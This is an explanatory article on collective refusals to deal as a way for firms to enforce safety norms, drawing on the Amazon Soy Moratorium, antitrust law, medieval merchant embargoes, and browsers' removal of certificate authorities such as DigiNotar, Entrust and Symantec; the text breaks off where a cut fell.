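# Industry-wide boycotts and collective refusals to deal as tools for enforcing safety norms

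## What a collective refusal to deal is

In July 2006 the companies that traded most of the soy from the Brazilian Amazon agreed to stop buying soy grown on newly cleared forest land. *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium* (Rausch, Reis and colleagues, 2026) puts the traders' share of the region's soy purchases at about 90%. The pact lasted until early 2026, when most of them left.

A collective refusal to deal is an agreement among firms not to trade with, certify or admit a particular company or class of companies. American courts also call it a group boycott. Firms have often used such agreements to keep prices high or exclude rivals. They can also use them to enforce a safety norm, a rule of conduct meant to prevent harm, whether or not any law requires it.

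A signatory is a firm that has joined the pact and that the other members expect to refuse to deal with the target. The target is the company that the signatories refuse, or threaten to refuse, to deal with. An outsider is a firm that has not joined and can still trade with the target. Coverage is the share of the target's trade that the signatories control. In the Amazon, the signatories were traders such as Cargill and Bunge, and the targets were farms with soy on freshly cleared land. Coverage was about 90%, so a refused farmer could sell only to the outsiders who bought the rest.

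### How it differs from other kinds of pressure

A firm's refusal is not collective if it made the decision on its own, even when other firms happen to do the same. Shortly before the soy pact, for example, McDonald's decided to stop selling chicken fed on soy from ecologically fragile parts of the Amazon, as Herro reported in *Soy traders agree to protect Amazon forest*. Under guidance from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, any company may refuse on its own to do business with another, but competitors who agree to do so may be committing an illegal boycott. The FTC gives the example of a purchasing manager who has a supplier that is always late and hears that other companies have already dropped it. The manager may drop the supplier too, provided there is no agreement with competitors to do so.

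In a consumer boycott, the final customers refuse to buy. Each buys very little, and nobody can hold them to a promise. Consumer pressure can still push firms into a pact of their own. Rausch and colleagues trace the soy agreement to a Greenpeace campaign and the boycott threats that came with it.

A government sanction binds everyone within the state's reach, whether or not they agreed to it, and the state punishes those who trade anyway. In Brazil, companies may not buy soy from illegally deforested land and face penalties if they do, an environment ministry official told the Associated Press for *Brazil soy industry's exit from moratorium on using Amazon land could spur deforestation* (2026). The traders' pact had no state penalties behind it and bound only the companies that had joined, which were free to leave.

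In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hartford Fire Ins. Co. v. California* (1993), Justice Antonin Scalia interpreted "boycott" in an insurance statute to mean refusing other, unrelated business with a target to make it give way on one transaction. Parties that merely hold out on a particular deal until they like its terms are agreeing on terms, as a cartel does. The soy pact shows how similar the two can be. A trader that turns away a load of beans because of the field it came from is refusing only that load. But the pact required traders to cut off the whole farm, including beans from fields cleared decades earlier, which put the rest of the farm's trade at risk over one field. The wider definition of a collective refusal used above covers both kinds, but cutting off unrelated business puts far more pressure on the target.

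### The forms a refusal takes

Signatories can refuse in four ways:

- They can refuse to buy, as the soy traders did.
- They can refuse to sell. The FTC took action against a national toy retailer that had persuaded several toy makers not to supply their full range to low-priced "club" stores.
- They can refuse to certify. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), a maker of gas burners complained that it could not get an approval its product needed.
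- They can refuse to admit a company to a shared facility or an association. The New York Stock Exchange once ordered its members to remove the private telephone lines that connected them to a broker-dealer outside the exchange.

How much a refusal hurts depends more on whether the target can replace what it has lost than on the refusal's form. The U.S. Supreme Court described two very different refusals in its 1985 opinion in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers*. In one, a stock exchange was so dominant that losing its members' lines would have devastated an outside dealer. In the other, a purchasing cooperative of about 100 office-supply retailers in the Pacific Northwest expelled a member, Pacific Stationery, in 1978. Pacific could still buy from the cooperative at the same price, but it lost a yearly rebate. In its last year of membership, the rebate was worth about $10,000, a little over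 a tenth of one percent of its roughly $7.6 million in sales.

Signatories can also refuse to deal with a third party because it still deals with the target. This is called a secondary refusal. The FTC has pursued retailers who used a boycott to pressure manufacturers into limiting their sales through the target, a competing catalog vendor.

The soy trade came close to a secondary refusal in January 2026. After the traders began to leave the pact, British and other European supermarkets, including Tesco, Lidl and Aldi, wrote to the heads of five large trading companies. The Brazilian news site Brasil 247 reported in *Varejo europeu mantém veto à soja da Amazônia após saída da moratória* that the supermarkets would keep barring soy from Amazon land cleared after 2008 and would assess each trader separately. So far this rule covers only the supermarkets' own supply. It would become a secondary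 refusal if they stopped buying all soy from a trader, including soy that met the rule, because the trader sold soy from newly cleared land to other buyers.

### The five working parts

Every such pact needs a rule, a way to detect breaches, a decision that a breach has occurred, the refusal itself, and terms of readmission, which are the conditions the target must meet before members resume dealing with it.

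The soy rule was unusually clear. Abiove's *Soy Moratorium*, the traders' association's own description of the pact, defines it as a ban on trading or financing soybeans from parts of the Amazon biome deforested after July 22, 2008. The traders had announced a two-year pause in 2006, and the 2008 date came later. A rule based on a date and a map leaves little to argue about, whereas a duty to "farm responsibly" would have left every case open to dispute.

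To detect violations, monitors compared satellite images from each crop season with a deforestation database from Brazil's space research institute and with the government's farm registry. One system covered the whole sector, farm by farm, so all the traders relied on the same findings. Rausch and colleagues attribute much of the high level of compliance to this.

Evidence of that quality makes the decision fairly easy. Other cases are harder, and the stationers' case shows what can go wrong. The cooperative expelled Pacific without explanation, notice or a hearing. Pacific later argued that it was expelled for running a wholesale business alongside its shops, while the cooperative said that Pacific had failed to report a change of ownership. The minutes of the directors' meeting do not establish which was the reason. A company in Pacific's position cannot tell what it would have to change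 to be readmitted.

The signatories then have to carry out the refusal, and each has a reason not to, since the goods they turn away may be saleable. A pact therefore needs a way to monitor its members as well as its targets. In the soy pact, independent auditors checked the traders' supplier lists every year.

Land cleared after the soy pact's cutoff date stayed ineligible indefinitely. Rausch and colleagues consider this a strength. Under Brazil's Forest Code, a landowner can eventually bring an illegal clearing into compliance, but under the pact the land never regained access to the main soy buyers, so clearing it was a poor investment. They also oppose moving the cutoff to 2020, because landowners might then expect another amnesty later. The argument is a good one for land, since rainforest can't be restored quickly. It applies less well to a company that can correct its conduct, because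 a permanent refusal removes one of the company's main reasons to improve.

### Why firms might enforce a safety norm this way

One reason for a collective refusal to deal is that the law doesn't prevent the conduct the companies want to stop. Brazilian law requires farmers in the Amazon to preserve 80% of their land but lets them clear the other 20%. Under the Amazon Soy Moratorium, traders agreed not to buy soy from any newly cleared land, even if the clearing was legal. Enforcement of the law was also uneven. According to Rausch and colleagues, as many as a quarter of soy properties have illegal deforestation.

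Reputation is another motive. A shopper in Europe can't tell which trader shipped the soy that fed a particular chicken, so a scandal about one supplier can taint everyone's product. Rausch and colleagues say that companies joined the pact partly because it helped them manage risks to their reputation and market access. This motive should be even stronger in an industry where one firm's accident can turn the public against every firm.

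The last reason is that careless firms undercut careful ones. If only some traders refuse soy from newly cleared land, farmers with old fields sell to those traders, farmers with new fields sell to the rest, and the clearing continues. Rausch and colleagues expect roughly this outcome if individual company pledges replace the pact. The careful trader also has to pay for its own monitoring. According to Swissinfo's *Sustainable soy*, companies that each check only their own supply chain risk duplicating the work while covering a much smaller area.

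The absence of a law explains why somebody might want a private rule, but any firm can adopt one by itself. Shared reputation and undercutting explain why a firm would want its competitors bound too.

### Why outsiders suspect it

Firms also complain that competitors are undercutting them when they want to get rid of a cheaper rival. A careful firm trying to shut out a dangerous competitor could sign the same agreement as a complacent firm trying to shut out an efficient one. Past boycotts give outsiders reason to be suspicious. The FTC's cases include physicians who used a boycott to keep a managed care organization from opening a competing facility, and California car dealers who boycotted a newspaper after it told readers how to use wholesale price information when shopping for a car.

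In the soy case the targets were the signatories' suppliers, not their competitors. According to *Soy Moratorium* (2026), by the law firm Lefosse Advogados, farm groups and committees of Brazil's Congress argued that the pact was a collective boycott by buyers, who were imposing conditions on farmers beyond those in the Forest Code. CADE, the Brazilian competition authority, took up the complaint and objected to competing firms setting purchase conditions together. If the traders had used the pact to push prices down, farmers it covered should have received less for their soy than farmers nearby, but Rausch and colleagues found no systematic difference. WWF-Switzerland, part of a network that defended the pact, funded their research, though they have published the data and code. CADE closed the case in October 2026 without ruling on the merits, after Brazil's Supreme Court had found the pact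 constitutional.

A pact among producers to refuse to deal with an unsafe competitor would raise a more direct suspicion of self-interest. Each member could gain customers that the target lost, and would profit from the refusal even if the safety complaint were weak.

### The basic legal terms

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, makes it illegal for firms to restrain trade by contract, combination or conspiracy. Violations can be criminal as well as civil. Under the U.S. Code's *15 USC 1*, a corporation can be fined up to $100 million, and an individual can be fined up to $1 million and imprisoned for up to ten years. The offence is the agreement, so a firm that refuses to deal on its own does not violate Section 1.

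Taken literally, the section would forbid almost any business agreement, since even two people who form a partnership restrain trade in some sense. *FactSheet AntiTrust*, an archived FTC leaflet, uses that example to explain why the Supreme Court long ago limited the ban to unreasonable restraints. Courts have two ways of deciding what is unreasonable. Under one, the rule of reason, a court weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. Since the test weighs only effects on competition, it is not obvious how a court should treat a gain in safety.

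Under the per se rule, some agreements are illegal without proof of their effect on the market, and courts will not consider the firms' justifications. Price fixing, bid rigging and the division of markets are the standard examples. The rule also covers some group boycotts, though the Supreme Court acknowledged in 1985 that it was "far from certain" exactly which ones.

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits and voids agreements between companies that have the object or effect of restricting competition. Its third paragraph allows an exception if four conditions are met. The agreement must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress; consumers must get a fair share of the benefit; every restriction must be indispensable to that improvement or progress; and the agreement must not let the companies eliminate competition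 for a substantial part of the products concerned.

An output restriction is an agreement among competitors to produce, develop or release less than they otherwise would. Article 101 lists agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment" among those it prohibits, and American courts consider whether a practice tends to reduce output when deciding if the per se rule applies. A collective refusal to deal instead limits whom the signatories deal with. One pact can contain both. If rival manufacturers promise to hold back a hazardous product until it passes a test, they have agreed to restrict output. If they also promise to cut off any manufacturer that sells it early, they have added a collective refusal to deal, and a court could examine each promise separately.

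## When the threat of refusal deters a breach

A pact works best when the threat of refusal is enough to keep companies within the norm, so that the signatories never have to refuse anyone. To deter a breach, the threatened refusal must lose the target more than it expects to save by breaching the norm. The signatories must also be willing to carry out the threat, even though they would lose business. Some pacts threaten a large enough loss, but their signatories are unwilling to impose it.

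### What the target stands to lose

Suppose a company can save c a year by breaking a safety norm. Each year, the breach has a probability p of being detected under the pact. Once it is detected, the company stops, and the signatories refuse to deal with it for T years. The company normally makes a profit of π a year, the signatories cover a share s of its trade, and it can replace a share r of the lost trade with business from outsiders. If profit falls in proportion to trade, the refusal costs the company s(1 − r)π a year.

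A breach lasts 1/p years on average, so the company expects to save c/p. Ignoring discounting, the threat deters the breach when

c/p < s(1 − r)πT

For example, a company might make a yearly profit of 100 and save 10 a year by breaching a safety norm. If the chance of detection is 0.25 each year, the breach lasts four years on average and saves 40. Once detected, the company faces a refusal that lasts one year. In a strong pact, the signatories have 90% of the company's trade and outsiders can replace 20% of what it loses. The refusal costs 0.9 × 0.8 × 100 = 72, which is more than the breach saves, so the company complies. In a weak pact, the signatories have 50% of the trade and outsiders can replace 60% of what the company loses. The refusal costs 0.5 × 0.4 × 100 = 20, so the company does better to breach the norm and accept the refusal.

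Some changes would rescue the weak pact and others would not:

| Change to the weak pact | Expected saving | Cost of refusal | Deters the breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 20 | No |
| Coverage rises to 90% | 40 | 36 | No |
| Outsiders can replace only 10% | 40 | 45 | Yes |
| Detection probability rises to 0.6 | 17 | 20 | Yes |
| Refusal lasts three years | 40 | 60 | Yes |

Higher coverage fails here only because the table holds r, the share of lost trade that outsiders replace, at 60%. In practice, r falls as coverage rises, because the remaining outsiders have to grow more to replace the same share. At 50% coverage, they would have to expand by 60% to replace 60% of the lost trade. At 90% coverage, they start with a tenth of the market and would have to grow more than sixfold. How quickly they can expand depends on the product. A grain dealer may be able to do so within a season,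 while a maker of advanced AI chips would need years to build a factory.

The inequality also limits which breaches a pact can deter. With these numbers, the strong pact deters any breach that saves less than 18 a year, and the weak pact deters any that saves less than 5. Companies will still take the shortcuts that save the most money, and those may well be the dangerous ones.

Discounting weakens the threat, because the savings come before the punishment. Let δ be the value today of 1 due in a year, about 0.91 at a 10% discount rate, and suppose the refusal starts the year after detection. Each further year of breach saves c now and risks, with probability p, losing s(1 − r)π next year. A one-year refusal therefore deters a breach if c/p < δs(1 − r)π. At 10%, the strong pact's loss of 72 shrinks to about 65, still far more than the c/p of 40. The company would have to discount the future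 at more than 80% a year before it chose to breach.

Delay matters more for a company that is short of cash. At a discount rate of 30%, the loss of 72 has a present value of 55 if the refusal starts the year after detection. If the signatories take another three years to decide, the present value falls to 25, which is too little to deter the breach. Discounting also limits how much a pact can gain from longer refusals. At 10%, the losses from a ten-year refusal are equivalent to about six years of undiscounted losses, and those from a permanent refusal to about ten.

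### Why signatories and outsiders trade with the target

A signatory that could earn m by secretly dealing with the target keeps refusing only if m < qF, where q is the probability that the other members catch it and F is the penalty they then impose.

Suppose the target's business is normally worth 5 to a supplier, and a supplier that breaks the pact has a one-half chance of being caught and penalized 20. The expected penalty of 10 exceeds the value of the business, so the supplier refuses to deal. But a target in trouble will offer better than normal terms. Under the strong pact it is losing 72, and it would pay almost that much to a signatory that could restore all its trade. To keep that signatory in the pact, the penalty would have to exceed 144. Under the weak pact the target is losing only 20 and would offer no more than that, so a penalty just above 40 would be enough. One signatory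 can rarely replace a whole market, so real offers would be smaller, but they would still rise with the target's losses.

The penalty F is also limited. A private pact can fine or expel a member, but the member can leave instead of paying, so F can't be much larger than the value of membership.

A firm outside the pact faces no penalty, and its gain depends on how many other firms have stayed out. When half the market will still deal with the target, the outsiders compete for its business and it pays close to ordinary prices. When everyone else refuses, the last outsider can charge nearly as much as the target would lose if no one dealt with it. Staying out is therefore most profitable when the pact is almost complete, which makes the last few firms the hardest to recruit.

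Secondary refusal gives the outsider something to lose. Suppose an outsider would gain 20 by trading with the target but earns 50 from its trade with the signatories. If there is an even chance that the signatories notice and cut it off, it expects to lose 25, so it stays away from the target. If enough outsiders made that choice, r in the weak pact could fall from 60% to 10%, and the threat would deter the breach. Secondary refusal would do little to deter an outsider that hardly trades with the signatories. The signatories also risk losing more business, because they must be ready to cut off a firm that has broken no safety norm itself.

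In 1240, Flemish wool merchants had rules for punishing anyone who broke a boycott. According to *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, a book chapter by the economic historian Avner Greif, a merchant of Ypres or Douai who ignored his guild's ban on trading with a town could no longer sell, lodge or eat with the other merchants. Anyone who disregarded his exclusion paid a fine of five shillings.

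### The German embargoes of Bruges

Medieval merchants protected themselves with refusals to deal. A ruler could promise to protect foreign traders and then rob them, or let his subjects do it, and the traders had no court to turn to. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast argued in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* (1994) that merchant guilds arose because they made rulers' promises of protection believable.

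A merchant who stayed away on his own could not deter a breach. In the model in Greif's chapter, trade grows until one more merchant adds nothing to its total value, and so nothing to the city's toll revenue. At that point the city can cheat a few merchants and lose almost nothing when they stop coming, even if each of them persuades ten others to stay away. But an embargo by every merchant puts the city's whole income from trade at risk. The city then keeps its promise if the amount it saves by withholding protection from a unit of trade is at most δ/(1 − δ) times its net toll on that unit. This is the target's inequality for the case of complete coverage and a refusal that never ends.

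The history of Bruges shows how hard it was to make such a threat believable. German merchants had held trading privileges there since 1252, but the city repeatedly violated those privileges. In 1280 the Germans and most of the other foreign merchants moved their trade to Aardenburg. After two years of negotiation, Bruges signed a new agreement and the merchants returned. The city then kept its word to the other foreigners but ignored its agreement with the Germans.

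Greif blames the way the Germans had organised themselves. Any German merchant who came to Bruges could join their local association, the Kontor, but it had no power over merchants still in their home towns. If it called another embargo, those merchants could come to Bruges and take the trade. The Italians and Spaniards had stronger organisations, so Bruges treated them better.

The German towns learned to discipline each other during a dispute with Norway. In 1284, after Norwegians pillaged a German ship, the towns stopped exports of grain, flour, vegetables and beer to Norway and posted ships in the Danish Straits to catch smugglers. Bremen's merchants refused to take part, so the other towns shut them out of every Kontor (trading post) abroad. Norway suffered a famine and gave in.

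When the Germans next left Bruges, from 1307 to 1309, no other merchants joined them, so the boycott covered fewer traders than in 1280. Yet this time Bruges honoured the agreement, and trade in Flanders grew for the next fifty years. On Greif's account, the city cared about whether the Germans could boycott it again.

A third embargo followed in 1358, when Bruges would not compensate German merchants for their losses in the war between England and France. By then the towns had formed a league, the Hansa, with an assembly whose decisions bound the Kontor. Any town or merchant that broke the embargo faced permanent exclusion. As the signatory's inequality predicts, Bruges offered privileges to towns that would defect. Kampen, which was not in the league, accepted, but Cologne, a member, refused. The embargo survived some trade by outsiders because the league's members kept to it, and Bruges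 came to terms in 1360.

Exclusion was a heavy penalty because guilds controlled things their members needed. Guild members often had a monopoly of retail trade in their own town and paid no tolls there, and a merchant who lost his membership could lose both privileges. Guilds could also be well informed about breaches and remember them for a long time. In 1343, during a Genoese embargo of the Persian city of Tabriz, a Genoese merchant named Tommaso Gentile fell ill in the Pamir mountains and took the shortest way home, which ran through Tabriz. Word reached Genoa, and his father had to explain the journey to the city's board of overseas trade. The board acquitted Gentile because he had carried no goods.

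That embargo ended badly for a different reason. In 1344 the ruler of Tabriz, who had confiscated the goods of many Genoese, promised to repay them and treat them well in future. Genoa lifted the embargo because of this promise, and its merchants hurried back, but many were robbed and killed. When a later ruler invited the Italians to return, they asked for guarantees that he could not provide.

*Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade* (von der Fehr and Harbord, 2011) reworks the 1994 model and concludes instead that guilds had to be able to restrict membership but did not have to punish members who broke embargoes. The German towns did punish them, and Bruges evidently thought that Cologne's defection was worth paying for. But three embargoes over eighty years are not enough to isolate the effect of this enforcement, because the towns' wealth and organisation also changed.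 The Hansa also used its discipline for more than self-defence. Greif notes that it later crushed competing groups of traders, whether or not they were more efficient.

### When refusing is in the signatory's own interest

A pact needs no penalty for members who break it if they would rather not deal with the target anyway. Greif (1993), in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, found an example among the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who worked around the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century and relied on agents in distant ports. An agent in Palermo could sell a merchant's pepper, understate the price and keep the difference. Greif argued that an agent who cheated one merchant lost the business of the others too.

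In Greif's model, a merchant turns down an agent who has cheated someone else because he would have to pay that agent more to keep him honest. Agents stay honest to keep getting work, and one whom nobody else will hire has less to lose by cheating again. Hiring someone else is therefore cheaper, so m is below zero in the signatory's inequality. This holds only while each merchant expects the rest to refuse. If merchants expect others to go on hiring the cheat, he has as much to lose as any other agent, and they have no reason to avoid him.

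The evidence comes from letters and legal papers in the Cairo Geniza, a synagogue storeroom. One of Greif's main cases concerns Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem whom others accused of embezzling a Maghribi's money. Merchants with no part in the dispute stopped dealing with him, and he complained in a letter that nobody would go into business with him.

Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, rejected this account. They pointed out that the Maghribis registered partnerships in court and sued over debts, in Muslim courts as well as Jewish ones. The traders also had Muslim partners, and a boycott among Maghribis could not have kept those partners honest. A report of cheating could take months or years to get around the Mediterranean, and people often disputed it when it arrived. Khallūf ben Mūsā of Palermo told a partner that he would never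 have joined him had he listened to what people said, so the partner's bad reputation had not prevented the partnership.

In his reply, *The Maghribi traders*, Greif (2012) found at most four lawsuits over agency between Maghribis in all the sources that Edwards and Ogilvie cited. Muslims made up between 1.1% and 1.8% of at least 550 known partners and agents. In Genoa, by contrast, non-Genoese sent or carried at least 18% of the value that went abroad through agents between 1155 and 1164. Greif's theory allows for some outside agents but predicts few, because an outsider doesn't depend on the group for future work. He also accused his critics of misreading Abūn's case by taking the word "court" in a translation to mean a court of law, when the original has *majlis*, which could be any place where people gathered.

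The small number of lawsuits is ambiguous evidence, as Greif says, because there would be few lawsuits if the courts were useless and also if they were so effective that nobody dared to cheat. His better evidence is that the Jewish court was weak. It struggled to track down agents who had moved away, and it charged no interest on late payments. The scarcity of Muslim agents also supports him, since Jews and Muslims cooperated readily in other kinds of business.

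The two sides ended up closer than their language suggests. In the published version of *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, Edwards and Ogilvie accept that some of the traders formed a web of trusted associates that helped to enforce contracts, but they deny that it was exclusive or had a clear membership. We can be fairly confident that a trader accused of cheating could lose business with people he had never wronged, but much less confident that a closed group was behind the punishment. A loose web can still hurt a target, but it cannot expel someone who keeps trading with him.

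Greif's mechanism applies to a safety norm only where a breach makes the target a worse partner. An insurer, for example, has its own reasons to avoid a careless operator. But soybeans from newly cleared land are as good as any others, so a trader has no such reason to refuse them, and a soy pact has to rely on penalties or pressure from customers.

### Keeping track of whom to refuse

Gossip is a poor way to run a boycott once the traders no longer know each other, and it can also be unfair. The historian Jessica Goldberg, whom Greif quotes, says that Abūn eventually cleared his name but had little success rebuilding his network.

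*The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models a solution inspired by the fairs of Champagne and the law merchant, the private commercial law of medieval Europe. Merchants at the fairs could bring disputes before a judge, but the judge could not seize the goods of someone who had already gone home. In the model, the judge instead keeps a record of unpaid judgments. Before a deal, each trader pays to ask whether the other has an unpaid judgment, and refuses to trade if he does. A trader who has been cheated can complain, and the judge awards damages. If the loser doesn't pay, the judgment stays on his record and nobody will trade with him.

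Checking the record costs money, so a trader might prefer to let others do it. In the model, only traders who have checked can file a complaint. Anyone who skips the check has no protection, so his partner will cheat him. A modern pact could likewise offer a benefit, such as help in a dispute, only to members who consult the list of refused companies.

The size of the award matters too. It has to be large enough to deter cheating and to make a complaint worth the trouble, but if it is too large the loser will abandon the market and never pay. If honest trade earns 1 each time, the system can sustain itself when

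(1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ max[α − 1, f(C)]

Here Q is the cost of a check, α is what a trader gets by cheating an honest partner, C is the cost of a complaint, and f(C) is what it costs the loser to pay an award that just covers the complaint. The left side is the value of all future trade after paying for the checks. It must be at least as large as the extra profit from cheating once, and large enough to make the loser pay the award.

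These conditions are less demanding than they look. In one example from Milgrom and colleagues, cheating pays seven times as much as honest trade, a check costs a third of the profit, a complaint costs three times the profit, and half the value of any payment is lost in transfer. Honest trade still survives if traders value the next deal at 90% or more of the present one. However, the model leaves out competing markets, so a merchant with an unpaid judgment has nowhere else to trade and r is zero. If he could move to another fair that didn't share the list, the record would deter him much less.

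The judge's record also makes readmission simple. A trader who pays what he owes can trade again, and everyone knows the terms in advance. A safety pact could do the same by listing the repairs or tests that would end a refusal.

### A laboratory test of expulsion

Historical cases rarely show what would have happened without the threat, but an experiment can run the same game with and without it. Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005), in *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment*, used a game in which each group member receives some money and decides how much to keep and how much to contribute to a common fund. The fund benefits everyone, but each member earns the most by keeping the money and sharing in what the others contribute. For example, if four people play and the experimenter doubles the fund and splits it equally, each dollar contributed returns two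 dollars to the group but only 50 cents to the contributor.

In some groups, members could expel others by majority vote. Contributions in these groups rose to nearly 100% of the money that members had received, and the groups earned significantly more than those that could not expel anyone. In the 2004 working paper, Cinyabuguma and colleagues reported that groups expelled only their lowest contributors.

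Contributions fell sharply in the last period, when nobody could be expelled any more, which suggests that the earlier high contributions had depended heavily on the threat. A later experiment, *Cooperation limitations under a one-time threat of expulsion and punishment*, allowed a single expulsion vote, after the fifth of 15 rounds. In one version, the players also voted after round 10 on whether to punish those who remained, and the prospect of that second vote raised contributions in the rounds before it. The threat of expulsion would be similarly weak when a pact neared a known end date, or when a company was about to leave the industry.

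Exclusion was much easier to enforce in the experiment than it would be in an industry. Players could tell who had contributed least, whereas a company can hide a breach for years. No outside firm was competing for an expelled player's business. Most importantly, the experimenters carried out each expulsion, so no member could vote to expel someone and then keep dealing with them in secret. The experiment is good evidence that people will pay to avoid exclusion, but it did not test whether signatories will keep refusing to deal when the target offers them a better price.

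## Detecting a breach and deciding whom to cut off

Outside the laboratory, firms that want to cut off an unsafe company have to find the breach themselves, judge how serious it is and then act. Browser makers have done this repeatedly since 2011, mostly in public, to companies called certificate authorities.

A certificate authority vouches for websites' identities. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks that an authority it trusts has signed the site's certificate, a file that ties the site's name to a cryptographic key. Any trusted authority can sign a certificate for any site, so a break-in at one endangers visitors to every site. Google, Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft each keep a list of the authorities their software trusts. If Google removes an authority from Chrome's list, Chrome users see a full-page warning when they visit a site that uses that authority's certificates.

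Each browser maker decides separately, which carries less legal risk than a joint decision. The makers share rules and evidence but have not promised to refuse the same companies, so their refusals are only partly collective. One refusal may still be enough, because site operators want every browser to accept their certificates, as Google noted when it proposed to act against Symantec's certificate business in 2017. A certificate authority that loses Chrome has little left to sell, so a refusal by one large browser maker has nearly the same effect as a refusal by all of them. But when only one browser shows an error, users often blame that browser.

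### Writing a rule that can be checked

Authorities and browser makers write the shared rules, the Baseline Requirements, in a body called the CA/Browser Forum. Under Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026), no single organization, including Google, can exempt an authority from them. A browser maker can add stricter rules of its own. For example, Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* that Chrome would stop trusting authorities' ECDSA P-256 keys from March 15, 2027.

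Many of the shared rules are exact enough for a program to check. In the spring of 2024, the certificate authority Entrust learned that about 26,668 of its certificates lacked a required link to its statement of practices. According to Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues*, Entrust replied that the omission did not affect security and that the rules were ambiguous. It kept issuing such certificates at first and proposed dropping the requirement.

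Entrust had a point about the link. Rules that a program can check often concern form, and a company can break them thousands of times without hurting anyone. But another rule gave Entrust five days to revoke the faulty certificates, and by May 1 it had revoked only 14,736 of them, or 55%. That kind of delay would be dangerous after a real break-in.

The test for removing an authority is much vaguer. Google asks whether the authority's value to Chrome's users exceeds the risk of keeping it, and decides at its "sole discretion". This lets Google act on a pattern of evasion that no single rule covers, but an authority can't tell how close it is to removal.

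### Gathering evidence

DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, shows how hard it is to judge a company from its own records. An intruder broke into its network on June 17, 2011, and issued the first false certificate on July 10. DigiNotar noticed the break-in on July 19 and revoked the false certificates it knew about. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) reports that DigiNotar did not tell Mozilla, even though some of those certificates were for one of Mozilla's own sites.

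On August 28, a certificate for google.com that DigiNotar had missed appeared in public. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012) concluded in *Black Tulip*, their report to the Dutch government, that attackers had used the certificate for weeks against about 300,000 people, nearly all of them in Iran. They identified 531 false certificates but could not be sure that they had found them all, because DigiNotar kept its logs on the servers that the intruder had taken over, and there were signs of tampering.

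Since nobody could reliably tell DigiNotar's genuine certificates from the false ones, the safe course was to reject them all. Mozilla at first exempted the certificates DigiNotar issued for the Dutch government, because the government's security team said the intruder had not reached them. The government then audited DigiNotar and withdrew that assurance, and Mozilla ended the exemption within days.

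Certificate authorities now submit each new certificate to a certificate transparency log, which anyone can search, and receive a signed timestamp as proof. Since June 2026, Google has required authorities to do this before issuing a certificate, and browsers reject certificates without that proof. An intruder can still create a false certificate, but can't use it against these browsers without leaving a copy in a log, where the site's owner could find it.

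The logs helped in October 2026, when a researcher found that eMudhra, an Indian authority, had generated eight signing keys so badly that an attacker could guess them. All eight were numbers below 256, and one was 4, according to Free Press Journal's *Why Did Apple, Google, Microsoft, & Mozilla Block Certificates From Indian Firm eMudhra?*. To prove this without handing the keys to criminals, the researcher signed the same message with all eight, which only someone who had the keys could do, as Root.cz's *Certifikační autoritě eMudhra unikly klíče, prohlížeče urychleně revokují* describes. Mozilla then recovered the keys independently.

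Google searched the logs and found no certificates issued with the compromised keys before the block. The browser makers could therefore start by blocking eight certificates instead of everything eMudhra had signed. Mint's *Google, Apple and Mozilla block 8 eMudhra certificates over weak keys* (2026) notes that a clean log does not rule out every kind of misuse. Old or embedded software may also keep trusting the eight certificates.

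Logs also record only the certificates an authority has issued, not how it runs its business. Symantec had let at least four other organizations issue certificates through its systems without proper oversight. Google's staff questioned Symantec for more than a month in early 2017, and the number of certificates in doubt rose from 127 to at least 30,000. Symantec insisted that only 127 were faulty. The two companies seem to have counted different things. Google objected that Symantec could not vouch for the checks behind the certificates, but a badly checked certificate can still be correct.

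### Hearing the accused company

Entrust had a chance to answer publicly for its failures, unlike Pacific Stationery, the retailer whose cooperative expelled it without explanation. Mozilla listed Entrust's failures and asked for a report by June 7, 2024, explaining their causes and proposing measurable remedies. Entrust met the deadline, and members of a public mailing list went through the report. One compared it with seven commitments Entrust had made after similar failures in 2020, including a commitment to plan revocations within the required time, and found that Entrust had repeatedly broken these commitments and was now offering some of them again.

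But on June 27, before Mozilla had finished, Google announced in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) that Chrome would stop accepting new Entrust certificates, citing six years of compliance failures and unmet commitments. Mozilla announced its decision on July 31. In *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS*, Wilson (2024) wrote that Entrust's latest promises did not differ meaningfully from those of 2020. A more favorable decision from Mozilla would hardly have helped Entrust by then, because few sites want a certificate that Chrome rejects. Where each company judging a breach can do this much damage alone, the accused company has to satisfy all of them.

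Fair procedure can matter to American courts too, but the browser makers do not submit their decisions to an outside tribunal. After Mozilla removed DigiNotar, a reader complained on its blog that it had acted as "judge, jury and executioner". Mozilla's Daniel Veditz replied that DigiNotar had no right to a place in its products and that users who disagreed could switch browsers. That answer is weak for websites, which can't choose their visitors' browsers. He argued more convincingly that leaving DigiNotar in place would have endangered many more people than removing it harmed.

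A company that judges a breach can also be a competitor of the accused. Google was starting its own certificate authority in 2017, when it moved against Symantec. sahsanu, in *[OffTopic] Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, shared Google's proposal on a web forum, and another user asked whether the new business had influenced the decision. Someone else thought Symantec's breaches were the more likely reason. The evidence favors that explanation. Outsiders could weigh the evidence because Google had published its reasons, whereas with secret evidence they would have had to take a competitor's word.

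### Choosing a penalty

Symantec's size made it hard to punish. In January 2015, its certificates made up more than 30% of all valid ones. Rejecting them all at once would have broken many sites, and users who see constant warnings learn to ignore them. In March 2017, Google proposed a gradual penalty instead. Over several releases, Chrome would cut the maximum lifetime of the Symantec certificates it accepted from 33 months to nine. For at least a year, it would also stop showing the "extended validation" status of Symantec certificates, a sign of stricter identity checks. Some site owners objected that even this would punish innocent customers, and others found the schedule too confusing to follow.

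After months of debate, Google settled on the timetable in Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017):

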